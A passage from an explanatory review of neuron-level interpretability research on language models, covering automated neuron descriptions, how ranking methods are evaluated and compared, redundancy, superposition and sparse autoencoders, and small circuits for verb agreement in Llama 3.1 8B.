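| First | Good | High |
| Deeper layers | Generally lower | Generally lower |

In the first layer, the graphs also correctly predicted nearly all the tokens on which the neuron did not fire. In later layers, the neurons' activations depended on more complex contexts, and ten examples captured less of their behaviour. A graph lists tokens, so it suits a neuron that responds to a fixed phrase much better than one that responds to a topic.

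The graphs predicted firing better than two simpler methods, including a table of each token's activations. However, the test texts were also all top examples, so the results only cover strong activations in the kind of text that activates the neuron most. They can't be compared with the figures from Huang and colleagues, who counted every activation above zero.

Building a graph for every neuron took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. Researchers can search the graphs for a particular token and its context, which is harder to do with written explanations.

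### Better sentences for Llama

Later work mostly kept using written sentences as explanations and improved how researchers write and select them. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama's gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, so the paper gave each neuron one description for its highest activations and another for its lowest.

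The top examples came from web pages and conversations with chatbots. Bills and colleagues had listed every token with its activation, whereas Choi and colleagues marked only the strongly activating tokens in the text, which led to better descriptions. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, on descriptions that had scored well and had it write 25 candidates for each set of examples. For one neuron in the last layer, an earlier version of the writer produced these, among others:

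| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

A single attempt could easily have produced the third description, so generating several and keeping the best helps a great deal, though each additional candidate helps less than the one before.

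Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations from a description, because a large simulator would have been too slow to score 25 candidates for so many neurons. This model scored each candidate on 20 top examples and five random texts that had not been used to write it. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

For comparison, one of the researchers wrote descriptions for 100 random neurons. This person saw the same examples, could check each attempt with the simulator, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron. The researchers then compared the best description of each kind on new texts:

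| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where the automated one did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 70B, given instructions | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second row is a useful check, because the trained simulator had learned from automated descriptions and might have favoured their style. The advantage shrank but didn't disappear. The automated method had 25 attempts per neuron and the person had three, so the result doesn't show that a single automated description is better than a single human one.

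The scores are also much higher than the average of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL. But the model, the texts and the simulator all differ, and the scored texts contain a larger share of top examples, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better descriptions. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the decline with depth in the two earlier studies doesn't hold for every model.

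Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator could learn associations between wording and activations that a human reader would not recognize. A more important limitation for explaining a particular output is that the descriptions rely on top examples. Some neurons with high attribution scores for an output had activations there well below their top values, so their descriptions may not apply to those inputs. For example, some "bible" neurons were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. This problem also affects researchers who use the descriptions to label neurons in a circuit.

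### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to both legal terms and types of tea, a one-sentence description will either leave out half of its behaviour or be too vague to predict when it responds. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) gives such a neuron several descriptions. A language model first lists everything that might explain the top examples, then breaks the list into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions into "modes". For each mode, a language model rewrites the description up to about five times, using the scores of its previous attempts.

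They tested four layers in each of three large language models. The table gives the range of the layer averages:

| Model | Modes per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. Both versions use the same modes, so the comparison isolates the benefit of rewriting and does not test whether several descriptions are better than one.

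The method is designed to maximize each description's score on the top examples that belong to its mode. A description of the legal mode could therefore score well on legal texts even if nobody had discovered the tea mode. To test the whole set of descriptions, a researcher could take the highest activation that any description predicts for each token and compare it with the real activation on all texts.

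The number of modes should also be interpreted with caution, because it depends on how finely the language model divides its list and on the settings of the clustering algorithm. Llama's neurons had about twice as many modes as those of the other two models, but this difference could come partly from the procedure. ROTATE, Avrahamy and colleagues' method for splitting a neuron's weights into vocabulary channels, offers a possible check. If the channels matched the neuron's modes, the modes would be less likely to be a product of the clustering.

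### How researchers evaluate descriptions

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey this field, including descriptions of attention heads and sparse autoencoder features. They sort the evaluation methods into five families:

- Predictive simulation has a language model predict activations from the description.
- Input-based evaluation compares activations on text that fits the description with activations on other text.
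- Output-based evaluation changes the unit and checks whether the output changes as the description suggests.
- Semantic similarity compares the meaning of a description with that of a reference, such as another description.
- Human evaluation has people judge properties such as correctness or readability.

Simulation is by far the most common way to test a description. The survey lists 11 studies that use the correlation between simulated and actual activations, and only three that intervene on a unit to test its description. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high correlation may reflect the simulator's ability to find patterns rather than the quality of the description. They see a growing demand for causal tests.

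Input-based tests do not use the simulator, but many measure only one kind of error. Atkinson and Feucht describe a 2023 method called SASC, in which a language model writes texts that fit a description. The score is the unit's average activation on these texts minus its average activation on unrelated ones, in standard deviations. For the imagined neuron that responds only to "2000", texts about 2001 would lower this score, so the test can detect a description that is too broad. It would probably not detect one that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to both legal terms and tea, texts written to fit "legal terms" will activate it strongly, and the unrelated texts may never mention tea. To find the omission, researchers need to start from the neuron's activations, as Huang and colleagues did when they measured recall.

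## Whether different methods select the same neurons

Two ranking methods can return different lists of neurons for the same concept. Researchers usually can't tell which list is right, because neurons have no human labels to check against, unlike words in a part-of-speech task. Several groups of neurons may also carry the same concept, so there may be no single correct list.

Researchers can sometimes set up a test for which they already know the correct answer. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a benchmark by Chang and colleagues (2024) in which the location of memorised text is known in advance. For concepts such as tense or gender, researchers have mostly relied on indirect tests.

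### Separating the ranking from the probe

In the usual test, a researcher ranks neurons with a probe and then measures how well the same probe predicts the concept from the top neurons. This is circular because a probe that can't detect a certain kind of pattern gives neurons with that pattern a low rank, and including them in the test doesn't improve its predictions either. The test therefore can't show that the probe missed them.

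The test also mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Suppose two probes each produce a ranking, and a researcher tests all four combinations:

| | Top neurons from ranking A | Top neurons from ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90% | 92% |
| Probe B | 78% | 80% |

Both probes do better with ranking B than with ranking A. The usual comparison makes ranking A look better because it tests each probe only with its own ranking (90% for probe A, 80% for probe B).

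Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested such combinations on real models. They compared the linear ranking by Dalvi and colleagues, in a slightly modified form, with the Gaussian ranking by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues and a new ranking called Probeless. Probeless needs only the average activation $q_i(z)$ of neuron $i$ on words with the value $z$, such as "past". Its score adds up the differences between all pairs of values:

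$$r_i=\sum_{z,z'}|q_i(z)-q_i(z')|$$

If a neuron averages 1 on singular words, 2 on dual words and 4 on plural words, its score is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, counting the difference between each pair of averages once. The score does not reflect how much the activations vary around these averages. A neuron that averages 10 on one tense and 12 on the other ranks above one that averages 0 and 1, even if the first varies widely and the second separates the tenses perfectly.

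The neurons were the 768 output dimensions of layers 2, 7 and 12 in multilingual BERT and XLM-R. The data covered nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as gender, case and tense, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, Antverg and Belinkov tested the three rankings, their reversed versions and a random order with both the linear and the Gaussian probe.

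In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than the random order and every reversed ranking did worse, as expected. In the rest, one probe could do better with random or deliberately bad neurons than the other did with its own top neurons. The Gaussian probe often outperformed the linear probe in this way on parts of speech, where memorizing words helps, and it memorized more than the linear probe in control tasks. Elsewhere it failed because the activations did not follow a Gaussian distribution.

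Using the same probe for each ranking gave a fairer comparison. With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but with many neurons its own ranking was better. The Probeless ranking usually gave lower accuracy than either.

### Testing the rankings by intervention

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top neurons and let the rest of the model predict the words. They counted a change as successful if the model predicted another form of the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". Predicting "prepared" would count as an error but not a success.

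Setting neurons to zero did not work. Ablating about 400 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, usually did not affect the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and no ranking was clearly better than the others.

Their other intervention moves each selected neuron towards its average for the new value $z'$:

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha_i\big(q_i(z')-q_i(z)\big)$$

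The factor $\alpha_i$ is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest. The table gives the success rates in layer 12 of multilingual BERT at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping much. The number of changed neurons is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
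| Spanish tense | 31% (130) | 18% (70) | 33% (60) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

Across all three layers, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases. In XLM-R it led in only 11, while the linear ranking led in eight and the two tied in five. Probeless also caused more unwanted changes. With 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, it changed 49% of the predictions, but only 37% in the intended way.

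Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode an attribute partly overlap with the ones the model uses. For example, the Gaussian ranking gave the best small sets of neurons for probing but did worst in the intervention.

However, this intervention favours Probeless. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference in means, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference, so Probeless selects the neurons that the intervention changes most. The Gaussian probe can also select neurons that differ between tenses only in their variance, and the intervention would barely move these even if the model relied on them. The type of intervention may therefore partly explain the Gaussian ranking's poor results. Ablation, which doesn't have this bias, showed no clear winner.

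### How much overlap to expect by chance

Another option is to compare the lists with each other. Suppose two methods each select 50 of 768 neurons and agree on 20. Their intersection over union (IoU) is:

$$\frac{20}{50+50-20}=0.25$$

Two random lists of 50 neurons, drawn from 768, would share 3.3 neurons on average (50 × 50 / 768), for an IoU of about 0.03. The two methods agree far more than they would by chance. Random lists that each contained 30% of the neurons would have an IoU of 0.18, so an overlap score is hard to interpret without the length of the lists.

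In multilingual BERT, Probeless selected 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and 100 in French. The two lists shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian method's lists were rarely this consistent across languages.

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) evaluated methods by how much the neurons they selected overlapped with those selected by other methods. They assumed that neurons selected by several methods are more likely to be informative. They compared Probeless, the Gaussian ranking, Mu and Andreas's IoU score and three linear probes (with L1, L2 and elastic net penalties). The concepts were 20 parts of speech, three semantic tags and ten labels for phrase boundaries, and the neurons were output dimensions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R.

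Probe accuracy is a poor test of how well a method selects neurons. A linear classifier identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy using 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons, compared with 96% using the top 100 from Probeless.

Their first measure, AvgOverlap, is a method's average IoU with each of the other methods. The second, NeuronVote, also considers rank. The other methods give each neuron more points the higher they rank it, and the neurons with the most points form a consensus list. The score is the IoU between this list and the tested method's own. These are the results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons:

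| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | NeuronVote, layer 6 | NeuronVote, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.515 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 | 0.544 | 0.391 |
| L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.545 | 0.395 |
| Mu and Andreas's IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.348 |
| L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | 0.177 | 0.183 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

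Fan and colleagues report that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but only the most similar pairs overlap that much. Probeless and the elastic net overlapped by 66% in the first layer, and the elastic net and L1 by up to 64%. Even Probeless had an average IoU of only 0.269 with the other methods, which means sharing about 42% of neurons if the two lists are of equal length.

Probeless was the most consistent method across models and layers. The elastic net and L1 agreed much less with the other methods in the last layer, which Fan and colleagues attribute to strong correlations between that layer's neurons. When neurons are strongly correlated, two methods can select different ones that carry nearly the same information, so low overlap doesn't necessarily mean either list is wrong.

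### When methods agree on the wrong neurons

High overlap doesn't mean that the lists are right either. For example, one neuron might respond to the ending "-ed" while the model uses another to keep track of tense. On a corpus where most past-tense verbs end in "-ed", all six methods could rank the first neuron highly, because they all use the same activations and labels and none of them measures the model's output.

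Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote the rest. Three of their six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. When they tried different groups of voters, the elastic net beat Probeless in three of 15 groups, and all three included the L1 probe. With L1 as the only voter, the elastic net scored 0.516 and Probeless 0.449. With Mu and Andreas's method as the only voter, the elastic net scored 0.216 and Probeless 0.274.

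A method can also agree well with others without being the most effective. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compared Probeless, a probe and a maximum-activation ranking by masking the neurons each selected. Masking the neurons selected by maximum activation suppressed the target concept most, but masking also damaged other concepts with all three methods.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, provide a more direct test of whether agreement is a sign of correctness. Their neurons are the outputs of the linear layers in attention and MLP blocks. They ranked these neurons in several ways, set the supposedly least important 30% to zero and measured perplexity, which should stay low if the ranking is good. One of the rankings uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the technique on which RelP builds. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

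| Ranking | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and input size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most repeatable rankings were by far the worst, and they also agreed with each other. In the attention layers, Wanda, mean activation and a ranking by weight size had an average IoU of about 0.72 with one another. The three attribution rankings had an average of 0.63 to 0.68, although one of them was a combination of the other two. A vote based on overlap could therefore have favoured the wrong group.

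Combining two good methods gave the ranking with the lowest perplexity in the table. But neurons that only LRP selected gave an even lower perplexity of 28, so disagreements between good methods are not simply errors.

Even good attribution methods can select quite different neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied RelP and a version of integrated gradients to MLP neurons in five models. For each of six tasks, they kept the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the examples. The two methods' lists for the same task had an average intersection over union of 0.16. Because the lists typically contained less than 1% of the neurons, this overlap is well above chance, but most of the selected neurons still differed.

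Their results for whole attention heads and MLP blocks show how much the choice of method can matter. The two methods' lists for the same task had an IoU of 0.23, while integrated gradients' lists for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56.

### Do the neurons matter only for their own task?

A drop in accuracy on one task doesn't show that the removed neurons are specific to that task. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a few "keystone" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose removal reduces accuracy on all four benchmarks to zero. Removing neurons at random had the same effect only when nearly 10% of all neurons were removed. A researcher who tested the keystone neurons only on law questions might wrongly conclude that they are specific to law.

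Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tested each set of neurons on other tasks. They used seven large language models and seven tasks. Three tasks were multiple-choice questions about Chinese, US and Swiss law (LexEval, LexGLUE and LEXam). The others covered mathematics (GSM8K), medicine (MedQA), physical common sense (PIQA) and translation (WMT19).

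For each task, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its gradient, averaged the results over training examples and selected the top 0.5% of neurons. They set these to zero and measured accuracy on separate test examples. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Model and task | Intact | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
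|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 80.1% | 0.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, PIQA | 78.8% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, LEXam | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, LexEval | 28.5% | 0.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, LEXam | 39.8% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIQA | 11.2% | 23.1% | 38.9% |

Removing the selected neurons nearly always reduced accuracy to almost zero. Onami and colleagues' figures show that removing random neurons changed performance by more than ten percentage points in 20 of 49 cases, often improving it, although they say it left performance almost unchanged.

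The accuracies may partly measure whether a model gives its answer in a form the test can score. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing would give about 50%. Qwen3 8B's score of 0% suggests that it stopped giving valid answers, not just that it lost its common sense. GPT-OSS-20B scored far below 50% even when intact.

In Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, removing one task's neurons mostly left the other tasks unaffected. In the two Qwen3 models, it reduced accuracy on nearly all tasks to almost zero. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Olmo 3 7B were in between, and removing their GSM8K neurons mainly affected GSM8K.

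Onami and colleagues then looked for neurons that were on all seven lists:

| Model | Neurons selected per task | On all seven lists |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (20%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4,945 | 359 (7%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 5,529 | 316 (6%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 8,396 | 474 (6%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 |

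When they removed all the neurons on each list except these shared ones, accuracy fell mainly on the task for which they had selected the list. This was true even of Qwen3 8B, so a few hundred shared neurons seem to have caused most of the damage to other tasks and made the lists look less task-specific than they were.

The evidence for specifically legal neurons is weaker. The three legal tasks had relatively similar neuron lists, and in the three models with the clearest separation, removing the neurons for one legal task tended to lower performance on the other two. But in four models, the legal lists also overlapped substantially with those for MedQA and PIQA, which may be partly because all five tasks are multiple-choice tests. Testing legal questions in another format and non-legal questions in the same format could separate the effects of legal content and format.

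Other studies have compared neurons across tasks. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues, who found that similar tasks shared more neurons than dissimilar ones. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that safety neurons overlapped with helpfulness neurons but had different activation patterns.

### Checks for a neuron ranking

A ranking should work on examples that the researcher did not use to create it. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selected units using 500 sentence pairs and tested the effect of ablating them on 500 others. Setting the selected units to a mean value lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop would have occurred without the ranking. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that ablating selected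 hidden-state units did about as much damage as ablating random ones.

The random neurons should be comparable to the selected ones. Many rankings favour neurons with large activations, and setting these to zero changes the network more than zeroing typical neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a control for interventions that set a neuron to a mean value. The control measures how many standard deviations each selected neuron moves, and moves random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. If a selected neuron with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves from 3 to 1, it moves four standard deviations, so a random neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to move by 0.4.

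In Llama 3.1 8B, this control had about 1% of the effect of moving the selected language neurons, so the size of the change did not explain the damage. The same control could be used to measure how much of Probeless's success comes from selecting neurons that its intervention moves further.

To check for specificity, a researcher can apply the same intervention to other tasks. Li and Subramani summarize the result with a specificity gap:

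$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the neurons selected for task $B$, and $n$ is the number of tasks. If removing a task's own neurons lowers accuracy on that task by 60 percentage points, and removing those for other tasks lowers it by 10 on average, the gap is 50. Single neurons were much more specific than whole attention heads and MLP blocks, for which the gap was only 0.7 points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with RelP.

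Finally, an intervention should produce the change that the ranking predicts. If a neuron supposedly controls tense, changing it should turn "makes" into "made" and leave the rest of the sentence intact. Lower accuracy alone could mean only that the intervention damaged the model in general.

Eswar and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients to find neurons whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. The two methods selected largely different neurons, but removing either set had the intended effect.

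## How many neurons carry a concept in each type of model

After ranking neurons, researchers have to decide how many to count. They might add neurons until a classifier reaches a chosen accuracy, or until a circuit reproduces most of the model's normal behaviour. Published counts range from two LSTM units for grammatical number to more than 2,000 transformer dimensions for syntax. Much of this variation comes from when researchers stop adding neurons and what they count as a unit, so the raw counts are a poor guide to which type of model concentrates information most.

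### Minimal sets in ELMo, BERT and XLNet

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applied the same procedure to four models: ELMo (a pre-trained LSTM that reads text in both directions), a transformer version of ELMo, BERT base and XLNet base. It defined a neuron as one dimension of a layer's output and counted the word embeddings as a layer. The researchers joined the outputs of all layers into one vector per word and ranked its entries with an elastic-net probe. They then retrained the probe on the top-ranked neurons, adding 1% of the network's neurons at a time, until its accuracy was within 0.5 percentage points of a probe that used every neuron.

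| Task | ELMo (3,072 neurons) | Transformer ELMo (7,168) | BERT (9,984) | XLNet (9,984) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 368 (12%) | 430 (6%) | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |
| Semantic categories | 307 (10%) | 716 (10%) | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |
| Phrase boundaries | 983 (32%) | 860 (12%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Syntactic roles | 1,014 (33%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) |

Syntax needed more neurons than parts of speech did in every model. The comparison between models depends on whether we look at counts or percentages. By percentage, ELMo seems to spread parts of speech over three times as much of its network as BERT does, but it needed slightly fewer neurons by count.

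The counts also depend on the stopping rule. When Durrani and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by two percentage points, the transformer version of ELMo needed 716 neurons for syntactic roles instead of 2,365, and all four models needed between 675 and 734. The large difference between the models on this task therefore came from the neurons needed for the last percentage point or two of accuracy.

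A second test better shows how widely BERT spreads this information. The researchers kept 20% of its neurons, set the rest to zero and used the original probe. On parts of speech, the probe was 90.2% accurate with the top neurons and 28.5% accurate with random ones. On syntactic roles, random neurons did almost as well as the top ones, at 71.1% compared with 75.1%.

Each count covers a whole set of labels, such as all parts of speech, and individual labels need fewer neurons. In every model, interjections and the word "to" needed few neurons, while plural proper nouns needed many. XLNet used fewer neurons per label than the other models, although its total was about the same. This is possible if each of its neurons serves fewer labels. For example, with 40 labels and 400 neurons, each label has 10 neurons on average if none are shared, but 40 if every neuron serves four labels.

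The models also differed in which layers contained these neurons. In most models, the neurons for parts of speech and semantic categories were mainly in lower layers and those for syntactic roles in higher ones. BERT's top neurons came from every layer, though those for syntax were still more concentrated in the last layers. Almost none of XLNet's came from its word embeddings. Because one probe was trained on all layers together, it could show differences between layers even where separate probes for each layer would have had nearly equal accuracy. But neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, and the L1 part of the penalty can select one of two similar neurons because of small differences between them, so the exact layer is less certain than the general trend.

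### Similar layers with different neurons

Even if two models need the same number of neurons to carry a concept, those neurons may not correspond. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compares the layers of versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet run on the same text, without using any labels. One measure takes each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another layer, then averages these correlations. Other measures compare whole layers and can show high similarity even if no two neurons match.

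Whole layers from different types of model were fairly similar, but their individual neurons were not. This can happen when each neuron in one model is a mixture of neurons in the other. If one model has two uncorrelated neurons $a$ and $b$ with equal variance, and another has $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, the two pairs contain the same information, but the best correlation between a neuron in one model and a neuron in the other is only 0.71. If each neuron were an equal mixture of 768 such neurons, the best correlation would be about 0.04.

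Wu and colleagues also calculated a localization score for each layer by subtracting a whole-layer similarity from the single-neuron similarity. The score mostly rose with depth, although in BERT and XLNet it fell first. The ELMo models seemed less localized than the transformers, but they had fewer layers and different training data, so this is weak evidence of a difference between LSTMs and transformers.

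The score here is high when a neuron has counterparts in other layers and models, whether or not it represents a recognizable concept, so "localized" has a different meaning than in the probing study. After fine-tuning on a task such as sentiment classification, the score fell in the top layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that high-level tasks may need several neurons. But fine-tuning could also produce specialized neurons with no counterparts elsewhere, which would lower the score even if very few neurons carried the task.

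### What "85% redundant" means

The best-known figures on redundancy come from Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, who studied BERT base and XLNet base. They grouped neurons with correlated activations, using this distance between neurons $x$ and $y$:

$$d(x,y)=1-|\text{corr}(x,y)|$$

They then kept one random neuron from each group and trained classifiers on those neurons. With a distance limit of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy across 11 tasks.

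A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, at which one neuron explains just 9% of the variance in another. The discarded neurons were therefore not necessarily near-copies of those kept, though the result shows that these classifiers could work without them. To look more closely at similar neurons, Dalvi and colleagues used a distance limit of 0.3, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. About 95% of the resulting groups contained neurons from a single layer or adjacent layers.

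They also used a probe's ranking of neurons to look for the smallest set needed for each task. BERT needed 290 neurons for parts of speech and 750 for phrase boundaries, the largest set for any task in either model. That largest set was 7.5% of the 9,984 neurons, so at least 92% were unnecessary for each task. The sets kept at least 97% of the full accuracy, although the study's introduction describes this as no loss in performance.

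For syntactic roles in BERT, the minimal set had 330 neurons, compared with 1,500 in the study by Durrani and colleagues. The two studies came from largely the same researchers and used the same model and type of probe. They differed in the loss of accuracy they allowed and in the strength of the penalties.

Whole-sentence tasks needed between 10 and 400 neurons. For these tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the task and used only the vector at its special sentence token. The sets are small partly because fine-tuning gathered the relevant information in that vector.

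All these neurons could be removed from the classifier's input. BERT and XLNet still ran with every neuron in the layers they used, so the figures don't mean that BERT would work with 85% of its neurons deleted. Durrani and colleagues point out that zeroing an unimportant neuron in a lower layer can change important neurons above it.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition gives another reason why a concept may not have its own neuron. In the following example, two neurons store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart:

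| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Tea | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean tea or music, so the neuron is polysemantic. The network can still distinguish the concepts by using both neurons. It takes the dot product of the current activations with each row of the table and replaces negative results with 0. For a text about law, the products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0.

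This method weakens detection when concepts occur together. For a text about both law and tea, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network detects both concepts at half strength. If all three concepts occur, the activations cancel and the network detects none of them. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely appear in the same text.

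A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the three concepts from the two neurons. It converts the activations $x$ into a longer list of features $f$ and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f$$

This version leaves out some offsets. Training favours features that rebuild $x$ accurately while few are active at once. If the three rows of the table become the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, with $b=0$, the SAE has one feature each for law, tea and music. An analyst can then read three features that each have one meaning instead of two neurons with mixed meanings, which is why many researchers moved from neurons to SAEs. But the SAE can make errors, and for the text about law and tea it rebuilds (0.25, 0.43), half of the original activations.

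A narrow test can also hide superposition. If every test sentence is either about law or about none of the three concepts, neuron 1 is 1 for the law sentences and 0 for the rest, so it looks like a perfect law neuron.

### A few hundred neurons for verb agreement

Circuit researchers had largely assumed that neurons would need much larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on four types of sentence in Llama 3.1 8B:

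| Sentence type | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple | The parents **are** |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers **like** |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like **does** |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars **have** |

One study compared MLP neurons with the output dimensions of MLP blocks, attention blocks and layers, and with SAE features. It scored every circuit by its faithfulness and completeness.

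When the researchers ranked units with integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output dimensions. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons, at most 0.04% of Llama's 458,752, were enough to match the SAE features. The comparison favoured the SAEs in one respect, because a circuit could include their reconstruction error as an extra unit.

The attribution scores of MLP neurons had more extreme values, which partly explains why fewer neurons were enough to account for most of the effect. The high-scoring neurons were also spread fairly evenly over the layers, while high-scoring MLP output dimensions were concentrated in the last two. Arora and colleagues found the same hundredfold difference in Gemma 2 2B, and MLP neurons also had a clear advantage over output dimensions in the 9-billion-parameter version. On these models, MLP neurons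 performed similarly to SAE features, and increasing the number of features in the smaller model from about 16,000 to 65,000 made little difference.

The researchers also examined a circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have". At the subject ("secretaries") and the following preposition ("near"), middle-layer neurons tracked whether the subject was plural. At the last noun ("cars"), neurons in the final layers tracked the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages and was part of the circuit at both the subject and the preposition.

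A circuit with few neurons can still be complex. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections between 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%.

The 200 neurons may not be the only set that works, either. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the same task, which is to choose which of two names should complete a sentence. These circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, not individual neurons. Two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections were each 100% accurate on their own but shared only 96 connections.

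Removing either circuit lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, even though most of the other circuit was still there. The 96 shared connections may have been essential, or the remaining connections may have interfered. Either way, a circuit can pass both tests without being the only sufficient one. No one has shown this for the agreement neurons in Llama, but the possibility makes "200 neurons are enough" a safer conclusion than "these 200 neurons carry agreement".

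### From one question to fifty

The same study traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct processes the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to its capital.

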